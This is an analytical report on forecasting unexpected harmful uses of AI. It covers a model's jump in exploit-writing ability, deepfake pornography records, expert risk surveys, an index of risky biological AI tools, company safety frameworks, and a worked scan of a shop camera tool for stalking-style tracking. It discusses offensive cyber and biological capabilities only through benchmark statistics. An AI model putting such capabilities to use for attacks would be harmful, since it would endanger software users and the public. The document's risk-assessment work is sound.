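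What forecasters should watch depends on what caused the jump. If it came from direct training, they would be able to anticipate the next one from a list of the developer's training tasks. If it came from general improvement, that list might look harmless, and every model that got much better at programming would need testing for cyber capabilities.

### Whether the trend gave warning

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested AI models' cyber skills since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. The institute called the model a step up in a field that was "already rapidly improving".

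Epoch AI tried to measure the size of the step by combining about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. It estimated that the step came seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which would have reached this level of ability in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. On Epoch AI's estimate, a forecast based on the trend would have predicted the ability but dated it seven months too late. That error would have failed the test that Fye and colleagues applied to technology forecasts, which would have allowed just under six months for a prediction made in April 2025 about November 2026.

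However, nobody could have drawn exactly this trend line in March 2026. Epoch AI built the index after the model's release, and two of the tests that most clearly separate the model from its rivals, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, did not exist until then. Several older tests had become too easy to show large differences between the best models. Cheng and colleagues say that no public test of exploit development was hard enough for Mythos Preview when they first examined it. The institute's results are better evidence that there was a warning, because its staff collected them as the models came out.

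The size of the jump also depends on how a test awards credit:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox, several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full control achieved for 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |
| The institute's simulated attack on a company network, average steps completed out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

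The Firefox test suggests a ninetyfold improvement, but the network simulation shows a gain of about 40%. The simulation, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours, gives credit for partial progress. Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps, a sign that a later model might finish. Scores on a test that counts only complete successes can stay near zero while models steadily improve, and then rise suddenly. Anyone who relied on such tests would have had little warning. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of that model, but it was little help in predicting what the company would announce a month later.

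Anthropic did have one measure that was rising steeply beforehand. The company tests models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and adds up how much money each model could take in a simulation. The total doubled every 1.1 months on average for models before Opus 4.5, and has doubled every 0.7 months since then. The latest version of the test uses only 12 contracts, so one valuable contract can change the total a lot.

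A failure on release day can also be misleading. In the tests the institute first described, Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial system. But according to Epoch AI, the institute has since reported that the version released in April completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the institute's simulations have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so its staff cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The scores also don't measure how many people would try.

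### What incident records leave out

An incident record collects harms and near misses that somebody has noticed and reported. One well-documented incident is enough to show that people use a technology in a certain way and that they had started by a certain date. For example, it was clear by December 2017 that people would use machine learning to make fake pornography.

It is much harder to tell from such records how common a use is. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They concluded that deepfake pornography had affected 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. But only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 had their names and biographies on pages that linked to an undressing app.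 In other cases only a search result remained, and the image may have been deleted or never existed. The total therefore ranges from 8 to 50, depending on what counts as an incident.

Both numbers could still be too low. The search could find only pages that Google had indexed on the chosen sites, under the names of public figures. It would miss a picture that someone makes of a colleague and shows to a few friends. Shultz and colleagues add that EU rules depend on victims to find and report the images. The Reddit forum was documented early because its members posted in public and used famous faces.

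Traffic figures don't depend on victims coming forward, but they count visits rather than images or people. One person may have made many of the 6.3 million visits to undressing sites in October, and some visitors were probably just curious. The figure also omits anyone who runs the software on their own computer.

Records also grow when people search harder. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws disclosed by 21 organisations, most of which had access to Mythos Preview or similar help. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The model may be very good at finding flaws, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of it for this purpose. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and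 raised four false alarms. A rise in reported misuse of AI could likewise reflect more misuse, more searching or both.

The most serious omission for estimating a base rate is the systems that caused no trouble. The ten sites that Mantzarlis examined were on the list because they offered to undress people, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all image-editing programs that people misuse in this way. To find that share, a researcher would have to do for image software what Andriani and colleagues did for drugs, perhaps by taking every face-swapping or photo-editing tool released in a given year and checking each one for misuse.

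Providers could supply some of the missing data. A company that runs its system through a website can count both the requests it receives and the abusive ones it detects, which would give a rate of detected misuse. The EU regulation mentions monitoring and reporting misuse as one possible safeguard for such companies. In 2021, the European Parliamentary Research Service suggested systematically collecting data on how deepfakes develop, circulate and affect people. But companies have a reason not to publish embarrassing figures, and nobody can count requests to a model that people have downloaded. At least two of the undressing sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download.

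A lack of reported harm after release is just as hard to interpret. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview could not be very dangerous, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that the similar scores came either from the early version of Mythos Preview or from tests too easy to distinguish the two models. Anthropic also limited Mythos Preview at first to companies and developers who wanted to repair software, so a lack of attacks in those months would have shown little about what would happen once criminals could use it.

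## Expert surveys and structured reviews of AI tools

Governments and companies often turn to expert judgement when few harms have been recorded. Organisers may show the experts a list of risks, a set of tools, a scenario, or a question about what will happen by a set date. This choice largely determines whether the exercise can reveal an unplanned use.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They held three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

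Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to rate risks from the AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups. Each expert rated only familiar groups, and 120 said they knew about "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". This group covers systems with abilities, such as deception, weapons development or cyberattack, that could cause mass harm through misuse, a conflict with human goals or a malfunction. A separate group covers people who use AI to develop weapons or carry out attacks. This division resembles the one between capability and use, although Saeri and colleagues accept that the two groups overlap.

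For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the following five years. The lowest level was negligible. The highest was catastrophic, meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert who gave 20 points to catastrophic harm, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial and 20 to minor would be rating the risk at 3.5 out of 5. That is almost exactly the average for dangerous capabilities, which came top in a near tie:

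| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 21.5% is the average opinion of specialists in AI risk, and it may be too high. Some of them had volunteered, and they rated their own fields. Earlier research found that such specialists often think extreme outcomes are more likely than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

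Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%.

Readers also cannot apply the 21.5% to a drug-discovery program, because the question did not separate specialised systems from general-purpose ones. One respondent wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as AI systems get larger, which suggests that at least this respondent had general-purpose models in mind.

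### Developers of specialised systems

Saeri and colleagues asked separately about developers of general-purpose AI and developers of specialised AI, meaning entities that create systems for specific applications or industries. The experts typically considered both groups moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to legal liability, damaged reputations and regulation. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to general-purpose developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

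Respondents differed on how much control specialised developers have over their systems. One, writing about toxic content, held them responsible because they choose the training data and filters, and are usually "the only actors with full technical insight into model internals". Another, writing about discrimination, said that they often inherit decisions from the platform they build on, and may switch on its bias detection and trust that it works. Both can be right, because the definition covers companies that build their own systems and companies that adapt someone else's. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could change what its own software rewarded, but a company that adapts another developer's chatbot for hospital bookings may be able to change little in the underlying model.

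Saeri and colleagues justify concentrating on general-purpose developers on the grounds that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so one safeguard may reduce several risks. This reasoning applies poorly to a specialised tool, which may be dangerous in only one way and which a general-purpose developer cannot change.

A third respondent thought users should bear more responsibility than general-purpose developers. The respondent compared AI to a knife, arguing that if manufacturers were held responsible for knife crime, they would end up making blunt knives. The toxicity estimates in the drug-discovery software present the same difficulty.

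### Uses missing from a fixed list

Each of the main harmful AI uses and abilities described so far fits under one of the 24 risks. Sexual deepfakes belong under fraud and targeted manipulation, whose definition mentions "humiliating or sexual imagery". The reversed drug software belongs under weapons, and the prediction of race from X-rays under discrimination or loss of privacy. But these headings cover almost any harm of their kind, which makes them too broad to direct attention to a particular system. Nobody could have worked out from them that a drug company's toxicity estimates needed closer examination.

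A use that fits none of the headings is even harder to find this way. Participants in the annual conservation scan submit their own issues, but Saeri and colleagues describe no step at which an expert could add a risk to the list of 24. The list was based on existing frameworks, so it could not have included a use that nobody had written about.

Even when a survey lists a risk, its scoring system may not measure it properly. One of the 24 risks was the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covered harm to an AI system. The experts found the question hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

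New ideas are most likely to appear in the written comments. One respondent asked for another category of affected people, such as loan applicants rejected by a bank's biased AI, although the existing category of "affected stakeholders" arguably included them. The organisers showed participants the full comments along with AI-written summaries. Such summaries help find common themes but may omit a remark that only one person made, which is probably how an unlisted use would first appear. A simple improvement would be to ask every participant what is missing from the list and have a person read all the answers.

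### An index of biological tools

Reviewers who start from actual tools can be more specific. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research organisation, produced a Global Risk Index of AI tools for biology. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the reviewers selected and scored the tools:

1. They defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the planning of experiments.
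2. They found 1,131 tools: 890 by searching the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches.
3. They shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities.
4. They picked 57 finalists to cover a range of tasks, types of tool and capabilities relevant to misuse.
5. They assessed each finalist's misuse-relevant capabilities, along with its maturity and availability, and combined the results into one score.

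According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the reviewers rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing a follow-up assessment). The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria says that more than 60% of the Red tools were open source. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), which summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives the share as 61.5%, or 8 of the 13. Developers cannot recall an open-source tool once people have downloaded it. The same summary adds that only 3% of 375 biological tools had safeguards.

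The scoring method may account for some of that 61.5%, because availability counted towards the score. An open tool was presumably more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. To judge whether the most capable tools are unusually open, a reader would need the share of open tools among the other 44 finalists, and preferably a separate score for capability alone.

The index also gives no base rate. The 13 high-concern tools are 23% of the finalists but only 1.1% of all the tools the reviewers found. The reviewers chose the finalists partly for their advanced capabilities, so the share of high-concern tools overall is probably well below 23%. It could still be well above 1.1%, because nobody fully assessed the other 1,074 tools.

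Outsiders also cannot check the individual ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalists the reviewers assessed. A public ranking of the most worrying tools would help an attacker, which is a good reason for secrecy. But unless the reviewers keep a private record, nobody will be able to score the index's accuracy later.

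The index is best suited to cases in which someone uses a tool's intended function for a different aim. Some of the Red tools, for example, predict mutations that might help a virus evade immunity, which vaccine researchers have good reason to study. A reviewer can identify this danger from a description of the tool. A use like Marsilid's, which depended on an effect nobody was looking for, would be much harder to find, because the reviewers scored capabilities they already considered relevant to misuse.

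Someone rating one tool at a time could also miss a danger that arises only when tools are combined. Zakaria warns that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries, particularly when people combine capabilities in new ways. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, raises the possibility that AI agents will use several biological tools together. Rating every pair of finalists would take 1,596 assessments, and rating every pair from the full list would take 639,015. Reviewers would do better to start with a few harmful aims and look for combinations that would serve those aims.

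The index will also go out of date quickly, since most of the finalists had appeared within the 18 months before the research. RAND is building a successor that will eventually search the web for new tools and use a language model to sort them for expert review. Developers will be able to enter a tool's characteristics into a calculator that estimates its risk. Both should help with tools that nobody has rated yet, but they will help less with unexpected uses of old tools unless RAND also reassesses tools that have not changed.

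### A virology test passed years early

Experts sometimes identify the right capability but get the date badly wrong. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. One question was when an AI model would match the best of several teams of specialist virologists on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030.

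The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median forecast was more than five years too late. Fye and colleagues' test for technology forecasts would have allowed an error of less than two years for a prediction that far ahead.

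The respondents misjudged when the capability would arrive, although it was on the questionnaire and they took it seriously. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model passed the test. Frequent testing would have helped more than a longer list of capabilities, which would not have corrected the date. The researchers discovered the mistake only by arranging a comparison between the models and the virologists.

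A wrong date can have much the same practical effect as an omission. A government that trusted the median forecast might have planned to have safeguards ready by 2030, and would have been unprepared in 2025. The experts thought safeguards could reduce the risk. In a related scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, they estimated the annual risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

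In a later study, forecasters made the opposite error. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting biology tasks in a laboratory. Half the point of such a trial is to see whether good answers from a model turn into practical success. The organisers chose at random which novices could use AI models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks:

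| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, skilled generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no clear benefit from AI. The virologists made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so their ranking may also be due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

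The two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon models would score well on a test but overestimated how soon they would help beginners in a laboratory. Moving every forecast date earlier to correct the first error would have made the second one worse.

The second group's estimate of epidemic risk also casts doubt on the first group's reasoning. A model had already passed the virology test when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, so if passing it raised the annual risk to 1.5%, their respondents should have given a figure near that. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the first group's estimate without the test result, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned how the novices had done. The comparison is rough because the second group were mostly different kinds of specialist and answered a slightly different question. Still, it suggests that people may revise their estimates less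 than they said they would when the event was hypothetical.

### Scenarios and separate estimates

The methods so far require somebody to have already thought of the risk, the capability or the tool. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to add events that nobody has considered. One team writes detailed stories about possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the process repeats with new stories.

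The idea comes partly from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government gave insurers an imaginary scenario in which a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction, and insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a story moves an event from the last group to the second. Their mathematical model builds on a standard formula from insurance:

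$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of damaging events up to time $t$, $Z_i$ is the loss from each one, and $X(t)$ is the total loss. If one kind of accident happens every ten years on average and costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The example also includes a worse event, which the underwriters expect once in 200 years at a cost of $50 billion. This adds $250 million a year to the expected loss, which an analyst relying only on past accidents would leave out.

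The added amount depends heavily on the underwriters' guess. If the right frequency were once in a thousand years, the new event would add only $50 million a year. Underwriters usually have records of past claims, but few exist for new uses of AI. The experts in the biological studies also had little past data, and they made large errors in both directions.

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart should help with one source of error, since people who have spent weeks on a story may come to believe it. Carpenter and colleagues' analysis supports this separation. They also want the stories to describe in detail the causes of the harm and what might have prevented it. But detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. A bomb on one named corner at 11 a.m. is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in the country. The underwriters therefore need to know whether they are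 assessing the exact story or every event like it.

Dark speculation is still a proposal. Carpenter and colleagues argue from their model that it gives better estimates than history alone under reasonable assumptions about costs, but they don't present a trial of it. The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent because it asks insurers to estimate losses, not likelihoods. A fair trial would give the same specialised tools to a dark-speculation team and an ordinary panel, seal both sets of answers, and several years later compare them with what people had done with the tools.

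The method has an advantage in finding new uses because it starts from a harm, as a problem-first search does. It cannot show how many catastrophes remain unimagined. Its writers may also all imagine the same ones, so the choice of writers would matter at least as much as the mathematics.

### What AI companies promise to look for

AI companies could run such searches on their own systems. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many of them promised to publish safety frameworks, policies for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%.

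Most of the companies monitor between two and four named categories of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Stelling and colleagues also looked for any commitment to search for risks outside the named categories, for example through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm without a fixed list of things to try. None of the 12 companies commits to a process for this, and all of them scored between 0% and 10%. Three come closest:

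| Company | What its framework offers |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Suggests that red-teaming may reveal new risks |
| G42 | Suggests that red-teaming may reveal new risks |
| NVIDIA | Says it may test for "emerging risks" |

On the scoring scale, 10% means that a framework barely mentions the subject. A company that matched the best competitor on each of the 65 criteria would score 54% overall, three times the median, but no more than 10% on this criterion, because no competitor scores higher.

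The criteria companies use to choose their risk categories can easily exclude new uses. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it meets conditions such as being plausible, severe and measurable. Cohere leaves out some risks because it considers the studies of them immature. These rules are sensible for setting thresholds, but a use that nobody has tried will have no studies and no established measure. A company could keep its strict rules for thresholds and list weakly supported possibilities separately, much as horizon scanners do with wild cards.

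Meta goes further than most in one respect, because it starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the events that might cause them. This could reveal unfamiliar ways for a known harm to occur, but the search covers only the outcomes that Meta has already named.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies had promised in these documents, so a company with a low score may still look for new risks. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the reviewers gave no credit for work outside the framework because it might have been a single experiment. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, the organisation behind the review, had helped G42 write its framework, though G42 did not score highly for finding unknown risks.

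Companies may have a legal reason to promise little. A California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A company that promised to search for unknown risks could face a difficult dispute over whether it had searched hard enough. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a specific activity, such as a yearly session with outside specialists and a record of every idea they raised.

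These arrangements mostly don't cover small developers of specialised systems. The Seoul commitments and the California law concern frontier AI companies, so a business like Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would normally have no such framework to follow.

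## A worked example of scanning a specialised AI tool

A small developer with no safety framework could still run a modest scan. Suppose a company is about to sell a tool that counts shoppers using ceiling cameras, so that shops know how many tills to open. Its most worrying use is tracking individuals. For example, a security guard could use it to find out when a former partner comes in. The tool and all its figures are invented for illustration. The example shows how the steps and the arithmetic work. It does not show that a scan would find anything as surprising as Marsilid's effect on mood, because tracking is an easy danger to think of.

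### Describing the tool without its purpose

People who hear the name "shopper counter" tend to think about counting shoppers. Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?* explains how the psychologist Tony McCaffrey gets around this functional fixedness, by breaking an object into parts and asking whether the description of each part implies a use. In one puzzle, people have to join two steel rings using only a candle and a match. Wax is too weak, and the word "wick" suggests burning. Someone who calls the wick a piece of string is more likely to realise that it can tie the rings together.

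People trained in this technique solved 67% more problems than a control group, according to *Innovation Relies on the Obscure*. The problems were puzzles with solutions, so the result only indirectly supports using the technique on a tool that may have no dangerous use.

For the shopper counter, the two kinds of description might look like this:

| Part | Described by purpose | Described without purpose |
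|---|---|---|
| Input | Shop footage | Colour video and distance measurements from above, with the time |
| Intermediate step | Removal of duplicates | A judgement of whether two views show the same person |
| Output | Visitor numbers | The number of people in an area each minute |
| What it has learned | Counting shoppers | Finding human bodies from above and telling them apart |

"Removal of duplicates" is the part closest to tracking, though it sounds harmless. If two cameras can see the same shopper, the tool has to recognise that it is one person. *Spatio-Visual Fusion-Based Person Re-Identification for Overhead Fisheye Images* (Cokbas, Ishwar and Konrad, 2022) tested this in a large classroom with two ceiling cameras and up to 80 people. Either camera alone gave a count much too low, and adding the two counts gave a total much too high. Matching people between the cameras reduced the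 average error to between five and six people.

Cokbas and colleagues matched people across images taken at the same moment, which falls short of tracking them over time. Position was the best clue, since two people cannot stand in the same place. On a separate set of recordings of 20 people, position alone gave about 94% correct matches, compared with 80% for a network that compares people's appearance. Appearance might also help recognise someone who comes back next week, but position would not. The description should therefore state whether the tool relies on position or appearance.

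### Searching from the tool and from the harms

A tool team receives the description and lists what somebody could do with each part. A harm team starts from known harms, such as stalking, burglary and punishing staff who join a union. It works out what each harm would require, then asks whether the tool could supply it. A burglar wants to know when a building is empty, which the ordinary count would reveal. A stalker needs to recognise one person on different days and know who that person is.

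Using both directions makes sense because IKEA customers in *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses* found exaptive uses both ways, though more often when they started with a problem. Both teams should include people who would work with the tool, such as shop managers and guards, because in a survey of drugs, practising clinicians had discovered most of the new uses.

The teams work separately. Before comparing their lists, the organiser removes any harmless uses from the tool team's list, because the harm team was not looking for those. Suppose the tool team's list then has 40 uses and the harm team's has 30, with 12 on both, making 58 different uses in total.

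### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many uses are missing from both. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wildlife. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) traces it to the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If a third of the second catch are marked, the marked fish are probably about a third of the population.

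In the shopper example, the harm team found 12 of the tool team's 40 uses, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the uses, then its list of 30 implies a total of 100:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

By this estimate, 42 uses are on neither list.

Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many defects remain in a program after two people have inspected it. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) compared six versions and preferred Chapman's, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. It gives 97 uses here. Unlike the simple formula, it also gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common.

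Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. The formula assumes that the harm team is as likely to find a use that the tool team missed as one that the tool team found. Suppose there are another 50 uses that neither team could have thought of, perhaps because no member has ever worked in a shop. The lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 150.

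The same error occurs, less severely, when some items are just harder to find than others. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated thousands of inspections of a program with 30 defects. When two average inspectors looked for defects that were all easy to find, Chapman's version gave a median estimate of 29. When 20 of the 30 were hard to find, the median fell to 13, because the inspectors kept finding the same easy defects, which made it look as if few remained.

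Other software studies support this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute such underestimates to assumptions that software work does not fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

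### Two hazard workshops at a clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) describe a real exercise much like this one in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. Two groups of five people looked for hazards in a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group listed 61 risks and the other 72, and a capture–recapture estimate put the total at about 190.

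Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics took blood samples. Both also largely missed poor communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Potts and colleagues partly blame the task diagram both groups used, which covered only what the service controlled. Two teams scanning the shopper counter could likewise miss the same problems if both relied on the company's description. The harm team should therefore work out what each harm requires before it sees the description.

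Deciding which risks matched was also difficult. Two researchers who compared the lists separately agreed only moderately at first, and they eventually counted each partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches in full would have lowered the estimate to roughly 150, while ignoring them would have raised it to roughly 260. The shopper estimate is just as sensitive to the number of matches, since 15 matches instead of 12 would give 80 uses, and 10 would give 120.

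Matching is much easier when each item has an identity number. Gjertsen and colleagues used pairs of official registers to estimate deaths from accidents at work in Norway over four years, and obtained totals of 246 and 265. This is a good result for the method, since four registers together contained 246 such deaths, although some may have been missing from all four. Deaths are also much easier to define than possible uses of a camera.

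### Allowing for dependence between the teams

The estimate can also be too high if the teams look in different places, which could happen if they are given opposite starting points. Their lists will then overlap less than chance would suggest, and the smaller the overlap, the more remaining uses the formula predicts. With only two lists, nobody can measure which error is larger.

The best option is to try several assumptions. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) did this for killings by US police. Government statisticians had used two lists to estimate 7,427 killings over eight years, assuming that the lists were independent. But a killing that attracted publicity was probably more likely to be on both lists. Lum and Ball measured the dependence between homicide lists in five other countries, using at least three lists for each country.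 Applying those measurements to the US raised the estimate to about 10,000.

Their adjustment uses an odds ratio, which says how much being on one list multiplies the odds of being on the other. The estimated number of missing items is multiplied by the same ratio:

| Odds ratio | Uses on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (teams tend to find different uses) | 21 | 79 |
| 1 (teams are independent) | 42 | 100 |
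| 2 (teams tend to find the same uses) | 84 | 142 |

Lum and Ball report that most pairs of lists in their work had a ratio above one. That seems likely here too, if one company picks both teams. A third team would make it possible to estimate the dependence between each pair, but not to count uses that none of the three teams could imagine. The third team should be made up of different kinds of people, perhaps from a charity that helps victims of stalking.

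A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, using Chapman's version to decide whether a program needed another inspection generally worked better than the usual practice of never inspecting twice. If the company wants to list at least 80% of the uses, the two teams should keep looking, because they have listed 58 of an estimated 100. A higher true total would only strengthen the case. An estimate that the list was nearly complete would be much less useful, because shared blind spots could easily have produced it.

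### How many flags would be right

A panel then has to decide which of the listed uses are dangerous. Seventeen tools with 58 uses each would give a regulator about 1,000 candidates. Suppose that 1% of these could cause serious harm, and that the panel is as accurate as the UK health scan that Simpson and colleagues scored, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 73%. The second column of figures repeats the calculation with 5% dangerous:

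| Out of 1,000 candidate uses | 1% dangerous | 5% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous uses | 10 | 50 |
| Dangerous uses caught | 7 | 36 |
| Dangerous uses missed | 3 | 14 |
| Other uses flagged in error | 267 | 256 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2.6% | 12% |

When 1% of uses are dangerous, the panel flags 274 uses and is wrong about 267 of them. It is much more likely to flag a dangerous use than any other use, but there are 99 times as many of the others. At 5%, a flag is nearly five times as likely to be correct, but the panel misses 14 dangerous uses instead of three. A regulator who judged the panel only by its false alarms would think the 5% case was better.

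Nobody has measured a panel's accuracy at recognising dangerous uses of AI, so the figures from medical technology are only a stand-in. Even at the upper ends of that study's two confidence intervals, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80%, fewer than 5% of flags would be correct at the 1% base rate. With a sensitivity of 71%, specificity would have to exceed 99% for half the flags to be correct.

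For the shopper counter alone, the panel would flag about 16 of the 58 uses at the 1% rate, and there is roughly a two-in-three chance that every flag would be wrong. A flag is therefore reason enough to spend a day or two on a test, but not to ban a tool.

### Cheap tests of the flagged uses

Researchers have already shown how to test for tracking. In *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification*, Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas (2026) recorded 86 people under four overhead cameras and invited teams to build systems that could recognise them. One part of the competition allowed only depth images, which people often consider more private because they record distances but not colour. In that part, the best system's first choice was still the right person 99% of the time.

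The company could ask 50 volunteers to walk under its cameras, then return a week later in different clothes. For each returning volunteer, testers would use whatever the tool records about appearance to find the closest match from the first visit. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The delay and the new clothes matter because Delécluse and colleagues compared people across camera positions and walking directions, which doesn't show that a system would recognise somebody on another day.

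A failed attempt would be only weak evidence that the tool is safe. Half the entrants in the depth competition identified the right person at most 31% of the time, using the same recordings as the winner. A company that had tried only a mediocre method might have concluded that depth images were safe. Testers should therefore give the tool some extra training, as a determined user might.

Suppose that tests like this recognise 90% of dangerous uses and clear 90% of the rest. At the 1% base rate, about 33 of the 274 flags would remain, and about six of those would be correct. The share of correct flags would rise from under 3% to about 19%. At a 5% base rate, it would rise to about 55%. These figures assume the tests don't make the same mistakes as the panel.

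Testing only flagged uses would not catch the three dangerous uses that the panel missed. The regulator could also test a random sample of unflagged uses, but with only three dangerous ones among about 726, a sample of 50 would probably contain none of them.

If a scan finds a dangerous capability, the developer may be able to remove it without making the tool much worse at its intended job. In the classroom, Cokbas and colleagues had an average error of 6.1 people using position alone, compared with 5.5 for their best combination of position and appearance. A company whose cameras overlap could therefore remove the appearance matching and lose little accuracy. The drug-discovery software was harder to fix because it needed its toxicity estimates to design safe drugs.

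### Watching users and scanning again

After release, the company should find out how customers use the tool. It could record how long shops keep data on individual people, whether they export it and which other systems they connect to the tool. Questions to customer support may be even more useful. If a shop asks how to follow one person between visits, that is a clear sign of demand for a use the company didn't intend.

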